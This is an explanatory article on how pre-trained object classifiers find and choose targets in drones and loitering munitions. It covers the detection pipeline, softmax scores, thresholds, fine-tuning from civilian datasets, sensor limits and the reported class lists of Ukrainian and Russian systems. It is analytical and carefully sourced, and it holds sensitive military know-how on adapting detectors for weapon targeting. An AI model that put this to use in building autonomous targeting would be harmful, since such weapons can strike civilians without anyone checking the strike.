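# Pre-trained object classifiers in autonomous weapons: how they work, which targets they recognise and where they fail

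## How a weapon can choose a target from an image

Some armed drones and missiles carry a camera and a small computer with an image-recognition model, which they use to find, follow or choose something to attack. Engineers train the model in advance on pictures of a fixed set of object types, such as "tank", "truck" or "person". In flight, the computer runs the model on the camera images to locate what seem to be objects of those types. Some weapons then mark these objects on a screen and wait for the operator, while others dive at them with nobody watching.

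An *autonomous weapon* is a weapon that, once a person has activated it, selects and attacks a target without further human intervention. The United States Department of Defense and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of armed conflict, define it similarly. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) focuses on what triggers the strike. After activation, the weapon strikes when its sensor readings fit a generalised "target profile", such as the shape or heat signature of a type of military vehicle. The user therefore cannot know beforehand which object the weapon will hit, or exactly when and where. The definition does not require AI, and the ICRC includes mines, certain loitering munitions and some automatic guns that shoot down incoming missiles. A weapon is not autonomous in this sense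 just because it flies without a pilot or locks on to a target that a person has already picked.

No treaty defines autonomous weapon systems. A United Nations draft of June 2026 covers systems that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention by a human operator (Sari, *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, 2026). It excludes any system for which the people planning or carrying out the attack determine the specific target or group of targets. In November 2026, governments agreed to keep working towards a possible accord until 2028, without committing to binding rules, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*.

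A *loitering munition* is an expendable armed drone that can search or wait over an area before diving on a target. The Center for the Study of the Drone's *Loitering Munitions* (2017) treated the waiting as a defining trait, because it gives the person aiming the weapon time to decide when and what to strike. Bode and Watts (2023), in *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, place the weapon between missiles and drones. It destroys itself on the target as a missile does, but it can also stay in the air, show its operator a picture and break off an attack, as a drone can. A homing missile has very little time and space to search, whereas a crew can launch a loitering munition before anyone knows where or exactly when it will strike.

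*Automatic target recognition* (ATR) is software that finds and labels possible targets in data from cameras, heat sensors or radar. For camera images, the usual tool is now a *detector*, a model that marks where objects are in an image and gives each one a class and a score. An *object classifier* in the narrow sense takes an image and returns only the class. The *class list* is the fixed set of object types that the model learned to name.

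A *target profile* is the pattern of sensor data that a weapon treats as a target. The simplest example in *Target profiles* (2019), a paper from Article 36, a British organisation that works for public scrutiny of weapons, is the mine. In the paper's indicative figures, an anti-personnel mine explodes when anything presses on it with more than 10 kilograms, and an anti-vehicle mine when anything presses with more than 150. These mines are designed for people and vehicles, but a mine detects only pressure, and many things other than soldiers weigh more than 10 kilograms. Every weapon that uses a target profile has some gap between what the user means to hit and what fits the profile, though its size varies a lot. Weapons with cameras also have this gap. In Article 36's podcast episode *Target profiles and labels*, the presenter remarks that a machine does not recognise a person as a person,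 but detects a pattern that its programmers have labelled "target".

### From a camera frame to an attack

Ukraine's Ministry of Defence has outlined how its "middle strike" drones, which attack supply routes and depots up to 200 kilometres behind the front, find and strike a target. The outline appears in Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare*. The ministry is describing its own weapons in wartime, and no independent test accompanies the outline. A person first flies the drone to a chosen square on the map. Software then takes over, working out the drone's position by comparing roads, rivers and terrain with stored satellite images. It recognises military equipment in the live video, puts a tracking marker on a valid target and steers the drone into its final dive.

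The search step takes in a search area set by a person, the camera's view and perhaps a stored map. It outputs a stream of frames, each with an estimate of where it lies on the ground. Each frame is a grid of numbers. A frame 1,920 pixels wide and 1,080 high holds about 6.2 million of them, three brightness values for each pixel, and no single value is enough to identify a truck.

The detector turns this grid into a short list. Each entry has a rectangle in the picture, a class from the class list and a confidence score between 0 and 1. For example, an entry might be a small rectangle near the upper left corner, "truck", 0.81. The software discards entries that score below a limit, which people set beforehand based on how much risk they accept. According to The War Zone's *Drone Warfare's Terrifying AI-Enabled Next Step Is Imminent*, two armies could set very different limits on the same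 drone, since a side in a desperate war may accept weak matches to make more attacks.

Finding an object and identifying it are separate tasks, even when one model does both. Engineers working on radar images used to build them as separate stages. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a design proposed in 1993 by Lincoln Laboratory, an American research centre. A quick pre-screening pass removed obvious background, a discrimination pass removed false alarms from the remaining regions, and a classification pass identified the objects that were left. The distinction is still useful for thinking about mistakes, because a weapon can miss a vehicle or can detect it and misidentify it.

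Next, the software compares the list of detections with the target profile, which can combine one or more classes with a minimum score, a permitted area and a rule for choosing among several matches. The model can recognise classes that are not in the profile, so a weapon that attacks only tanks can use a model that also recognises buses. If no detection matches the profile, the search continues. Otherwise, the software selects one object to pursue.

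In NATO's procedure for planned strikes, as Sari describes it, staff locate and describe a candidate target, check the quality of the intelligence, review whether the target is a lawful military objective and rank it against others. Before attacking, the crew must still confirm that they have found the listed target. Sari observes that when a weapon selects its own target, a match with the target profile serves as both validation and approval. Most of the earlier work has either been done before launch, for the whole category of target, or not been done at all.

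A detector processes each frame separately. Tracking software starts from the chosen rectangle and follows the object through later frames, identifying a truck as the same truck after it has moved or turned. The attack step uses the object's changing position in the image to correct the weapon's course until impact. Neither tracking nor steering depends on the object's class. Software that can track a patch of pixels can follow a truck, a cow or a doorway, so a weapon can lock on to a target without a class list.

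### Three arrangements of person and software

In *lock-on*, a person picks the target and software follows it until impact. Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who is now an analyst in a Ukrainian unmanned systems regiment, told Business Insider that many Ukrainian drones have this function. El HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo* relays his account, in which the operator finds and marks the target on the screen, and the drone keeps following it even if the connection fails in the last seconds of flight. Under the ICRC's definition, lock-on alone does not make a weapon autonomous, and the June 2026 draft also excludes it.

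With *operator approval*, the weapon searches for and proposes a target, and a person accepts or refuses the strike. Bode and Watts catalogued 24 loitering munitions from open sources and found that most existing types are advertised as working this way. They are advertised as letting the operator authorise attacks on targets the system has designated, watch through a two-way link and call the attack off. These are largely makers' claims, and outsiders know little about how crews use the function in combat. Bode and Watts hold that such munitions do not fit neatly into the category of autonomous weapons, because a person rather than a sensor reading triggers the use of force, though they doubt that the approval always amounts to real control.

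In *delegated selection*, software picks the target within an area and a class list that people set beforehand. Only this arrangement meets the ICRC's definition. People still do part of the selecting, for example by setting the weapon to look for enemy trucks in a certain valley, but the software chooses the particular truck. Sari considers greater autonomy, such as a weapon that develops and legally vets its own targets from start to finish, unrealistic at present because a small munition lacks the computing power, the access to intelligence and the means to judge whether a source is reliable.

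A Russian drone strike killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. According to Outlook India's summary of a New York Times investigation, operators sent the drone towards the station, and visual recognition software on board apparently chose the exact object to hit, probably propane tanks. Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and forensic investigators reached this view after examining the wreckage. Russia has not publicly confirmed it.

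Changing a setting, without changing the hardware, can turn lock-on into delegated selection. Some missiles lock on only after launch, once their sensor has come within range. If the crew fires such a missile at a particular vehicle that it expects to be in the search area, the crew has chosen the target. If the crew widens the search area and lets the missile lock on to any vehicle of the same class, the software makes part of the choice.

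### What jamming does to the choice

Lock-on needs a working radio link until the operator has marked the target, and operator approval needs one until the operator has agreed to the strike. Small drones mostly depend on a direct line of sight to their controller, which often limits their range to a dozen miles or less, and hills and buildings shorten it further. Relay aircraft and satellite terminals extend the range but add cost and weight. An enemy can jam the signal, use it to detect the drone, or use it to locate the crew and fire on them.

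Lock-on lets a drone finish its attack if it loses its connection in the last few seconds. Zhluktenko mentions that a steep dive alone can break a drone's satellite connection, even without jamming. But lock-on doesn't help if the operator loses the picture ten kilometres before reaching a target. The drone can then turn back, fly to fixed coordinates or look for a target by itself. Fixed coordinates don't help against a moving truck. An expert whom UNN interviewed for *Without GPS and constant communication* describes how the operator can instead guide the drone to the area, where it searches for the target and identifies it alone after the link is lost. The same expert thinks complete autonomy has serious limits, since an error during a long unsupervised flight could endanger civilians or friendly troops.

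A weapon that selects its own target needs no communication link after launch. *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians*, in International Business Times, reports that investigators noticed that drones recovered in the Zaporizhzhia region had no communication antennas. A drone without an antenna has no control signal to jam, but it also means that nobody can approve the strike or stop it.

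Besides countering jamming, Ukraine, which has the smaller army, hopes that autonomy will reduce the decisions each operator has to make and let one person handle many drones, according to UNIAN's *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль, навіть коли РФ глушить зв'язок з оператором*, a news agency report from August 2026. Some responses to jamming don't involve choosing targets. A drone that navigates by comparing the ground with a stored map may still be flying to a target that a person fixed before take-off. Zhluktenko says that every system now deployed keeps a person substantially involved, especially in choosing the target, but he serves on one side of the war and can hardly vouch for the other side's drones.

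### Stored profiles before learned ones

Weapons used stored target profiles long before anyone trained a neural network on labelled images. Article 36 lists landmines that respond to weight, torpedoes that respond to an acoustic signature and anti-armour munitions that respond to the shape of a heat source.

Delegated target selection does not have to depend on images, as radar-homing weapons show. The American HARM missile homes on the emissions of an air-defence radar that its operator has already identified. The Israeli Harpy belongs to the first generation of loitering munitions, which manufacturers developed in the 1980s and early 1990s. It flies to a set area, compares the radar signals it receives with a library of known hostile ones, and attacks when it finds a match, without further confirmation. Both weapons attack air defences, but a homing missile has only a short flight in which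 to reach its target, while a loitering munition, as Brookings' *Loitering munitions preview the autonomous future of warfare* explains, can stay up long enough to search for previously unknown missile sites. When Bode and Watts wrote, it was unclear whether any armed force had used the Harpy in its autonomous mode.

Cruise missiles have used image matching for decades. The Tomahawk's scene-matching system compared the terrain below with images stored in the missile, both to correct its course and to find its target. Later missiles, including the American JASSM and the Franco-British Storm Shadow, match the target itself and can aim for a chosen point on it. In nearly all of these missiles, the stored image shows one particular place, and the software only has to check whether the view ahead matches it. Human planners chose the target, often after much preparation, and the missile can abort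 if the match fails. The War Zone mentions some more advanced systems, chiefly for use against ships, that store a library of several target types and choose among them by rules set before launch. These systems are closer to a detector, which recognises categories of object and can therefore pick out any truck, including one that no planner has ever seen.

The newer part is how the target profile is made. Zhou and colleagues divide the history of radar target recognition by the source of the target's description. Researchers first derived it from the physics of how an object scatters radar waves, then designed distinguishing features by hand, and later trained networks to learn the features from data. Recent work combines learned features with physical knowledge. The change reached loitering munitions late. In 2023 Bode and Watts found references to AI technologies for only two of the munitions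 they catalogued. Since then, Ukraine's defence ministry has described trained recognition as working in its middle-strike drones, and investigators have reported finding it in Russian wreckage.

An image detector learns what a truck looks like from examples, whereas a designer can write down the 150 kilograms that set off a mine and an analyst can look up an entry in a radar library. People collect pictures and mark the trucks in them, and a training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers until its answers agree with the marks. The resulting target profile can cover a parked vehicle that emits no signal, seen from an angle that no stored image shows, but nobody can read the profile to see everything it covers. The ICRC's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* warns that such models are often extremely hard to predict, explain or test. This can make it hard for the user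 to know before launch what else, besides trucks, will fit the profile.

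## How a recognition model learns a fixed list of classes

A recognition model is a neural network, a long chain of simple calculations whose result depends on millions of adjustable numbers called *weights*. The weights start out random, so at first the network cannot tell a truck from a tree. Training adjusts them using images in which people have drawn boxes around the objects of interest and labelled them. A computer runs the network on an image, measures how far the output is from the labels, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this for every image, usually many times.

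Labelling images is slow and expensive. Lin, Maire and colleagues (2014) presented a set of 328,000 photographs of everyday scenes, with 2.5 million labelled objects, in *Microsoft COCO*. The objects belong to 91 types that a four-year-old would easily recognise. According to *Semantic Segmentation based Scene Understanding in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), the labelling took more than 70,000 hours, or about 35 years of full-time work for one person, and the set has 80 object categories. Engineers still use COCO to train detectors.

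### From raw scores to a label

The network's last layer, the *output layer*, has one output for each class on the list. It receives a few hundred or a few thousand numbers, called *features*, that the earlier layers have worked out from the image. For each class, it multiplies every feature by a weight and adds up the products and a constant. The result is a raw score, which can be negative or larger than 1 and so is not yet a probability. Dive into Deep Learning's *Softmax Regression*, a chapter of an online textbook, explains the usual conversion, *softmax*:

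pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ))

Here zᵢ is the raw score for class i, n is the number of classes, and exp(z) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power z.

Suppose a model has three classes and gives an object raw scores of 2.0 for tank, 1.0 for truck and 0.1 for car. The exponentials of these scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.11, which add up to about 11.2. Dividing each by the sum gives 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10, so the model labels the object "tank" with a confidence score of 0.66. The three results always add up to 1, whatever is in the picture, because the formula divides a fixed total among the listed classes. Adding 5 to every raw score would not change the results, since they depend only on the differences between the raw scores.

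Training also needs a number for how wrong an answer is. The usual choice is the *cross-entropy loss*, which depends only on the share that the model gave to the correct class:

loss = −ln p(correct class)

If the object in the example really is a tank, the loss is about 0.4. If it is a truck, the loss is 1.4, and if it is a car, 2.3. The loss grows without limit as the share of the correct class approaches zero, so confident mistakes produce the largest losses. The correction to each raw score is based on the model's share for that class, minus 1 if the class is correct and minus 0 if it is not. If the object is a truck, the differences are +0.66 for tank, −0.76 for truck and +0.10 for car, and the training step lowers the tank score a lot, lowers the car score a little and raises the truck score.

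A confidence score of 0.66 does not mean that the model is right 66 times in 100. Training can raise confidence without improving any answers, because the loss keeps falling as the scores move further apart, even after the label is correct. Doubling the three raw scores in the example raises the confidence from 0.66 to 0.86 but leaves the label as "tank". Dive into Deep Learning treats the match between confidence and accuracy as something to measure on images not used in training.

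### From one object to a whole frame

The calculation described so far identifies one object in one picture. O'Reilly's *Object Detection and Image Segmentation*, a textbook chapter, points out that a network trained only to classify makes no use of position, because a picture of a butterfly gets the same label wherever the butterfly appears in it. A detector has extra layers that predict rectangles around objects, and its training also penalises misplaced rectangles.

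One common design, explained in Dive into Deep Learning's *Anchor Boxes*, starts with a dense set of candidate rectangles. In an image 728 pixels wide and 561 high, five rectangles around every pixel make just over two million candidates. For each candidate, the model predicts class scores and a small correction to the rectangle's edges. The class list has an extra entry, "background", for rectangles that contain nothing of interest.

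During training, the software compares the candidate rectangles with those people drew. It measures how well two rectangles match by their *intersection over union*, the area they share divided by the total area they cover together. A value of 1 means they are identical, and 0 means they do not overlap. Candidates with too little overlap become examples of background. If the labellers marked only military vehicles, a candidate containing a bus is also treated as background.

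In use, the software first discards predictions that score below a set limit, the *threshold*. The tank in the example, which scored 0.66, stays on the list at a threshold of 0.5 but is dropped at 0.7, although the model is the same. *An Application-Agnostic Automatic Target Recognition System Using Vision Language Models* (Palladino, Gajewski and colleagues, 2024) describes a search for unexploded bombs in drone video of runways. It reports results at a threshold of 0.1, which lets through very weak matches. That can make sense for bomb clearance, where a team can check a false alarm before acting on it, but a weapon that dives on a false alarm does so before anyone can check it.

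Several rectangles usually remain around the same object, and a step called *non-maximum suppression* removes the duplicates. The software keeps the rectangle with the highest confidence, deletes any other that overlaps it by more than a set amount, then repeats this with the next-highest one left. In Dive into Deep Learning's example, a dog has three rectangles with confidence scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and a cat has one with 0.9. The weaker dog rectangles overlap the best one by 0.74 and 0.55. The limit is 0.5, so the software deletes both and reports one dog and one cat.

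If two trucks are parked so close together that their rectangles largely overlap in the picture, this step may cause the software to report only one. Some newer detectors, including YOLOv10 and the DETR family, skip the step because they learn to give a single rectangle per object. Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026), a team from European defence research institutes and arms companies, tested both kinds of detector in *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*.

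### The same features for every target

The *backbone* is the large part of the network that turns the image into features. Its early layers often respond to edges, colours and textures, and deeper layers combine these into parts and shapes. ESIEE's *Transfer Learning*, a university tutorial, describes the backbone as a reusable converter from images to features. A long straight edge may belong to a gun barrel, the roof of a lorry or the side of a fuel tank, and the backbone processes it the same way in each case. Images of tanks, lorries, people and fuel tanks all pass through the same layers, but each class has its own label, which people assigned in training, and its own set of output weights.

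The output layer contains only a tiny share of a model's weights. ResNet-50, a widely used backbone, has about 23.6 million weights and passes 2,048 features to its output layer. An output layer for those four classes needs 8,196 numbers, less than 0.05 per cent of the total.

Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, measured how well features learned on one set of classes work on another. They randomly split the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a set of about 1.3 million labelled photographs, into two halves and trained an eight-layer network on each. They then copied the first few layers of one network, froze them, and trained only the remaining layers on the other half's classes. Copying the first two layers barely reduced accuracy on the new classes. Accuracy fell slightly with three copied layers and more with four to seven. Some of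 the drop came from features that had become specific to the old classes, and some from separating layers that had adjusted to each other.

When the copied layers could go on learning, the drop disappeared, and the networks scored 1.6 per cent higher on average than networks trained only on the new classes. Copied features were less useful when one half of the classes contained only man-made things and the other only natural ones. By that division, tanks, trucks and fuel tanks are man-made and people are natural. Networks have grown far larger since 2014, but engineers still build detectors from copied layers. Of the eight detector families that Liezenga and colleagues compared in 2026, seven had been pre-trained on COCO.

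Engineers first *pre-train* the network on a large general image set, then *fine-tune* it for the task on a smaller one. In Dive into Deep Learning's *Fine-Tuning*, the engineer copies the whole pre-trained network except its output layer, adds a new output layer with one output per new class, and trains the network again on the smaller set. The new layer is trained from scratch, while the copied weights change only a little. The textbook's example is a shop that wants to recognise types of chair. Most pictures in ImageNet, the large general set, have nothing to do with chairs, but a network trained on them learns features for edges, textures and shapes that also help it recognise chairs.

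The engineer can also freeze the backbone and train only the new output layer, which often works when there are few new images. But according to *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), a surprising amount of detail from the image is lost before the last layers. A new output layer therefore cannot distinguish two vehicles that differ only in a lost detail.

Fine-tuning can also make a model worse at tasks it could already do. Liezenga and colleagues fine-tuned their detectors on VisDrone, a set of drone footage from Chinese cities, and tested them on military images. They measured average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that is higher when a detector finds more of the objects with fewer false detections. One large model's score rose from 18.7 to 25.8 on aerial images but fell from 29.7 to 21.9 on images taken from the ground.

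Some targets require no new images because COCO already has classes for them, including "person", "car" and "truck", along with buses, trains, boats and aeroplanes. It has no class for tanks or fuel tanks. Liezenga and colleagues dealt with the missing tank class by merging all the vehicle classes into one, "vehicle", and running the unmodified civilian models on footage that included T-72 tanks, armoured personnel carriers, cars and vans. Every model scored at least 41 on vehicles that were large in the picture. Some errors occurred because the models drew a rectangle around a tank that left out the gun barrel. A user would learn only that there was a vehicle, and a person would still have to judge whether it was a threat.

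### A class list is software

The class list is therefore part of the data and software, and it can change while the camera, computer and airframe stay the same. An exercise in Dive into Deep Learning turns a network with 1,000 ImageNet classes into one with two, hot dog and not hot dog, by training it further on 2,000 pictures. A weapon's maker could add "bus" to a list of military vehicles in much the same way, and someone who inspected only the airframe would not see the change.

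Inside the network, a class is a numbered output, and its name is only there for people to read. The output's meaning comes entirely from the pictures that people filed under it. Parrish, Corns and Schreiner (2025), in *Analyzing Identification Friend or Foe (IFF) of Armored Vehicles*, adapted civilian pre-trained models to use two labels, "friend" and "foe". They took 1,066 photographs of armoured vehicles from a public website and filed 497 of Western-made equipment under "friend" and 569 of equipment based on Warsaw Pact designs under "foe".

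The models therefore learned to tell Western designs from Eastern ones. According to the study, arms sales have spread vehicle types across borders, so a vehicle's silhouette is no longer a good guide to which side it is on. In Ukraine, for example, both armies use Soviet-designed tanks.

The models' accuracy on the test pictures ranged from 59 to 91 per cent. The team tested them on only one batch of roughly 30 pictures, taken from the 213 it had held back from training. A difference of ten percentage points is therefore about three pictures, which is too few to rank the models.

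It is less clear how long it takes to change the list. Palladino and colleagues at Draper, an American engineering laboratory, write that adding a class to a conventional model means retraining all of it, which can take days or weeks even on powerful computers. Their own system avoids retraining by accepting classes at run time, as words or sample pictures. Such models have since been adapted for real-time use, and Liezenga and colleagues included one in their comparison. Fine-tuning from a pre-trained backbone is also much quicker than training from scratch. For many military targets, the slow part is probably getting enough labelled pictures.

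### What still differs between targets

An object's size in the image may matter most. If a frame 1,920 pixels wide covers 200 metres of ground, each pixel covers about 10 centimetres. A truck 7 metres long is then about 67 pixels long, and a person seen from above, half a metre across, is about 5 pixels across. Software often shrinks the frame before running the model. At a width of 640 pixels, a common setting and the one that Liezenga and colleagues used, the truck is 22 pixels long and the person less than 2 pixels across. Training cannot restore the detail lost in shrinking. In the comparison, no model scored above 10 on small objects seen from the air, meaning objects with an area no larger than 32 by 32 pixels.

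Pose varies more for some targets than for others. A fuel tank has a fixed shape and stays where it is. A battle tank can turn its turret and raise its gun, and it looks different from the front, the side and above. People stand, crouch, lie down and carry things. If the training images don't cover these variations, the model has to rely on features learned from similar views.

Some classes are also broader than others, and their boundaries differ between image sets. In COCO, "truck" covers everything from a pickup to a petrol tanker. Objects365, another civilian set, has separate classes for pickups, heavy trucks, fire engines and ambulances, so a model trained on it can learn distinctions that one trained on COCO cannot.

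A class can also be hard to recognise because its members have few distinctive features. In the runway test by Palladino and colleagues, the system found and correctly named 95 per cent of one type of small bomb, a silver ball that looks like a baseball, but only 28 per cent of the artillery shells. The shells had few features the team could describe beyond their colour and bullet-like shape, and the system often mistook them for other munitions.

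The supply of labelled images is also very uneven. The military test set that Liezenga and colleagues used has 10,683 labelled people and vehicles in 3,316 frames, filmed at two sites in France and Norway. COCO has more than 200 times as many labels. Outsiders can't access the military set, so they have to use civilian pictures or whatever is on the internet.

### Visible, thermal and radar images

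An ordinary camera records colour and fine texture from reflected light, and by far the largest labelled datasets consist of ordinary photographs. But the camera needs light and reasonably clear air, and paint or netting can change the colours and textures that the model relies on.

A thermal camera records the heat that objects give off, so it also works in the dark. A running engine, a hot exhaust and a human body stand out against cool ground, but in hot weather a person can blend into the background. The same object can look very different as its temperature changes. A truck that has just stopped has a bright bonnet, while one that has stood all night may be hardly warmer than the road. A backbone trained on colour photographs still has useful features for outlines, but much of what it learned about colour is useless because thermal images have none.

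Of the sensors, radar produces images that differ most from photographs. Synthetic aperture radar builds an image from echoes collected by a moving antenna, and it works at night and through cloud. A metal vehicle tends to appear as a cluster of bright points rather than a clear outline, and the pattern changes with the angle. Noise called speckle makes the images grainy, and the top of a tall object can appear in front of its base. Zhou and colleagues warn that methods developed for ordinary photographs do not always work on radar images without adaptation, because the way an object scatters microwaves has little to do with how it looks. The output layer and the softmax formula work the same way for every sensor, but weights learned on photographs may be of little help with radar.

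### Small computers and short lists

A loitering munition is expendable, which limits what anyone will spend on its camera and computer. *Autonomous Target Acquisition (ATA) Tech Showcase* (Gray, 2023), a set of slides from the munitions branch of the US Air Force Research Laboratory, describes munitions as having cheap, less capable sensors, less computing power and less time than reusable platforms that direct fire. A munition has seconds to minutes to find its target, and its hardware must fit tight limits on size, weight and power.

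The model also has to keep up with the video. At 25 frames per second, it has 40 milliseconds to process each frame. If it needs a second, a drone flying at 30 metres per second has moved 30 metres before the result is ready. Smaller models are faster and use less memory. The models that Parrish and colleagues tried ranged from 9 to 324 megabytes.

Small models usually recognise objects less well. Liezenga and colleagues found that models with more weights did better on military images. Parrish and colleagues found no such pattern. On the pictures they used to check the fine-tuned models, the smallest model was right 76 per cent of the time and the largest 55 per cent. Their result probably reflects the small data set, because a very large model can easily memorise 853 training pictures instead of learning from them. The 2026 comparison is better evidence on size, because it tested several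 sizes of each detector on thousands of frames.

Shortening the class list saves a small computer very little memory. In ResNet-50, each extra class adds 2,049 parameters to more than 23 million. A short list helps because the model has fewer wrong classes to choose from. When Yosinski and colleagues trained the same network on 500 classes instead of 1,000, its error rate was 37.5 per cent instead of 42.5, even though it had only half as many training pictures. A small model also has fewer features with which to separate similar classes, so it is likely to cope better with "tank" and "truck" than with a dozen types of armoured vehicle. Each class also needs its own labelled pictures.

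### Training on synthetic images

Where real images are scarce, engineers can generate them from a three-dimensional computer model of the vehicle by calculating how it would look to a given sensor. The software places the vehicle in the scene, so it can label the images automatically. Video games have made this much easier for visible light. Gray notes that the games industry has done little for the other wavelengths weapons designers most want, such as thermal infrared and radar, where the result depends on how each material behaves at that wavelength.

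A model trained on simulated images can learn the quirks of the simulation along with the shape of the vehicle. Simulated metal may be too clean or simulated ground too even, and a feature that separates tanks from trucks in simulated images may be missing from real ones. Gray calls this mismatch a significant problem for the US Department of Defense and shows performance dropping when a model trained on synthetic data is given real sensor data, though the slides give no figures.

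The problem has persisted since 2023. Liezenga and colleagues write that earlier work has used synthetic images successfully, and they suggest more such work. They conclude, however, that capable systems need training on images from the military setting, and they recommend investing in new sets of real ones. But an army rarely has many pictures of an enemy's newest vehicle from every angle, or an accurate computer model of it, and without real images it cannot check whether the synthetic ones are any good.

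## The classes that fielded weapons have been trained on

Armies and manufacturers rarely publish a weapon's full class list. Outsiders rely on ministry announcements, advertising, interviews with developers and combat footage, nearly all of it from people who sell the weapon, use it or are attacked with it. The best-documented lists belong to systems in which a person normally picks the target or approves the strike. Accounts conflict about the person's role in the Hornet, an American-made munition that Ukraine uses in large numbers.

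### Maven, Saker Scout and Lancet

In April 2017 the US Department of Defense started Project Maven, which used software to pick out objects in drone video that its analysts had no time to watch. Colonel Drew Cukor, who ran the team, said that year that the immediate focus was 38 classes of objects, especially ones that mattered in the fight against the Islamic State group. The department's article *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year’s End* gives this number but does not name the classes. Analysts began using the software that December on video from small ScanEagle drones. According to UAS Vision, it looked for people, cars and types of building.

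Maven was a tool for analysts and did not steer a weapon. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists recounts that outside experts had advised the department to start with a narrow problem for which it had plenty of data, where lives were not at stake and an occasional failure would not be a disaster. Cukor said that AI would not be selecting targets in combat "any time soon". Within a few years, companies were putting similar software on armed drones.

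The Ukrainian company Saker had planned to sell AI services to businesses before Russia's full-scale invasion. Its Saker Scout drone can carry three kilograms of explosives up to 12 kilometres. According to The Decoder, which cites a 2023 New Scientist report, the drone can identify 64 types of military object. The Decoder does not list the types, and the figure probably comes from the company. Ukraine's defence ministry approved the Scout for combat in September 2023. According to the ministry, as reported in Shephard Media's *Ukraine approves artifiicial intelligence-enabled Saker drone for use in combat*, the Scout finds targets and sends their coordinates, which crews use to direct small attack drones. DroneXL (2023) adds that the crews check the targets before attacking. The Scout can also attack without human oversight, but the company said it was using this mode only on a small scale.

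It is unclear whether Saker's list includes people. New Scientist reported in 2023 that the drone attacked only objects such as tanks. Defensemirror.com's *U.S. Based AI Firm Helps Ukraine Identify Russian Targets* (2024) described the drone as able to identify Russian personnel, and reported that Ukraine was teaching drones to recognise Russian soldiers by their uniforms and the way they move. Saker may have added a class for people in the meantime, or the software may have recognised people from the start without treating them as targets.

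Russia's Lancet, a loitering munition made by ZALA, is unusual because some of its class names seem to have appeared on screen. In footage from October 2023, described in Defence Blog's *Ukraine raises concerns over AI-powered “Lancet” drone*, the display read only "target acquired". By March 2024, it was showing the names of vehicles, including the 2S1 Gvozdika, a self-propelled gun, and the Leopard 2, a German tank, according to SOFX's *Russia’s Lancet Drone May Have Autonomous Targeting Capabilities* (2024). SOFX inferred that the Lancet had object recognition, but the names are weak evidence of this. A scout drone still found the target first, so its crew may already have identified the vehicle, and whoever released the footage could have edited it.

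Western experts doubted at the time that the Lancet could reliably recognise objects, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, and in one video it locked on to an armoured vehicle but hit a pile of debris. Russian claims have since become bolder. At an arms fair in 2025, ZALA presented an export version as able to recognise "military and civilian targets", as Novichkov (2025) reported in *IDEX 2025*. The phrase could mean that the software treats civilian objects as possible targets, or that it has classes for them to tell them apart from military ones.

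Russian sources also disagree about which aircraft recognises the targets. In April 2026 a representative of Russia's arms export agency told the defence publisher Janes that the AI detection and tracking had gone into the Z-16E scout drone (Mandal, 2026, *DSA 2026*). A month later, *"Lancet" with AI destroyed Western equipment* (www1.ru, 2026), citing ZALA, described a system called IRRA that recognises target types on board the munition. Both accounts may be right, because the agency was selling export models and ZALA was describing Russian army use.

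### Lists that include people

The most complete published list is for ZIR, a Ukrainian kit that adds a camera, a small computer and a trained model to almost any attack drone. Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Developers Develop AI-Driven Automatic Guidance System for Kamikaze Drones* reports the developer's claim that ZIR recognises seven types of target, but the article lists eight: infantry, cars, minivans, trucks, air defence systems, artillery, armoured vehicles and tanks. Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian drones get smarter with AI system* (2024) repeats the number and the list, so two of the names may share a class.

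The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American research institute, interviewed Ukrainian officers and manufacturers for *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. The paper's list for ZIR is nearly the same, but it has "civilian automobiles" instead of "cars". Soldiers on both sides travel in ordinary cars and vans, which may be why a weapon's model has such a class. ZIR can track several objects at once and lets the user choose which one to hit, but the company aims to build a drone that finds and attacks targets in a set zone without communication.

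The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Smart weapons* also includes people as a category, describing neural networks that detect enemy equipment and personnel. Avengers Labs, a ministry platform on which companies train their models, has images of tanks, artillery, air defence systems, infantry and several kinds of drone. It is unclear from the label "infantry" whether annotators gave civilians their own class, labelled them "infantry" too or left them unlabelled.

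According to the ministry, Ukrainian units use more than 70 different systems with AI and computer vision to strike targets, over 200 companies in the country make AI-enabled drones, and a government marketplace offers 46 AI products. The ministry wants every drone on the front line to have such technology, and says a human operator makes the final decision on which target to attack. These figures come from a party to the war, and they count systems and companies rather than drones. CSIS reports that Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI features in 2024, equal to about 0.5 per cent of the nearly two million drones it made that year.

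The ministry's figures also cover marketplace products that work without a class list, including image stabilisation and automatic guidance in the last part of the flight. *Ukraine Is Training AI to Hunt Russian Targets* (Litnarovych, 2026) relays a claim that Ukrainian drones can lock on to "vehicles or personnel". These drones may have classes for vehicles and people, or their pilots may mark the target on the screen.

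### Hornet and Prism SKR

A defence source quoted in *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026) said that Ukraine used more than 10,000 Hornets against targets inside Russia in the three months to early September 2026, and that most of these strikes used AI guidance and targeting. Perennial Autonomy, an American company founded by former Google head Eric Schmidt, makes the Hornet. No class list for the weapon appears to be public.

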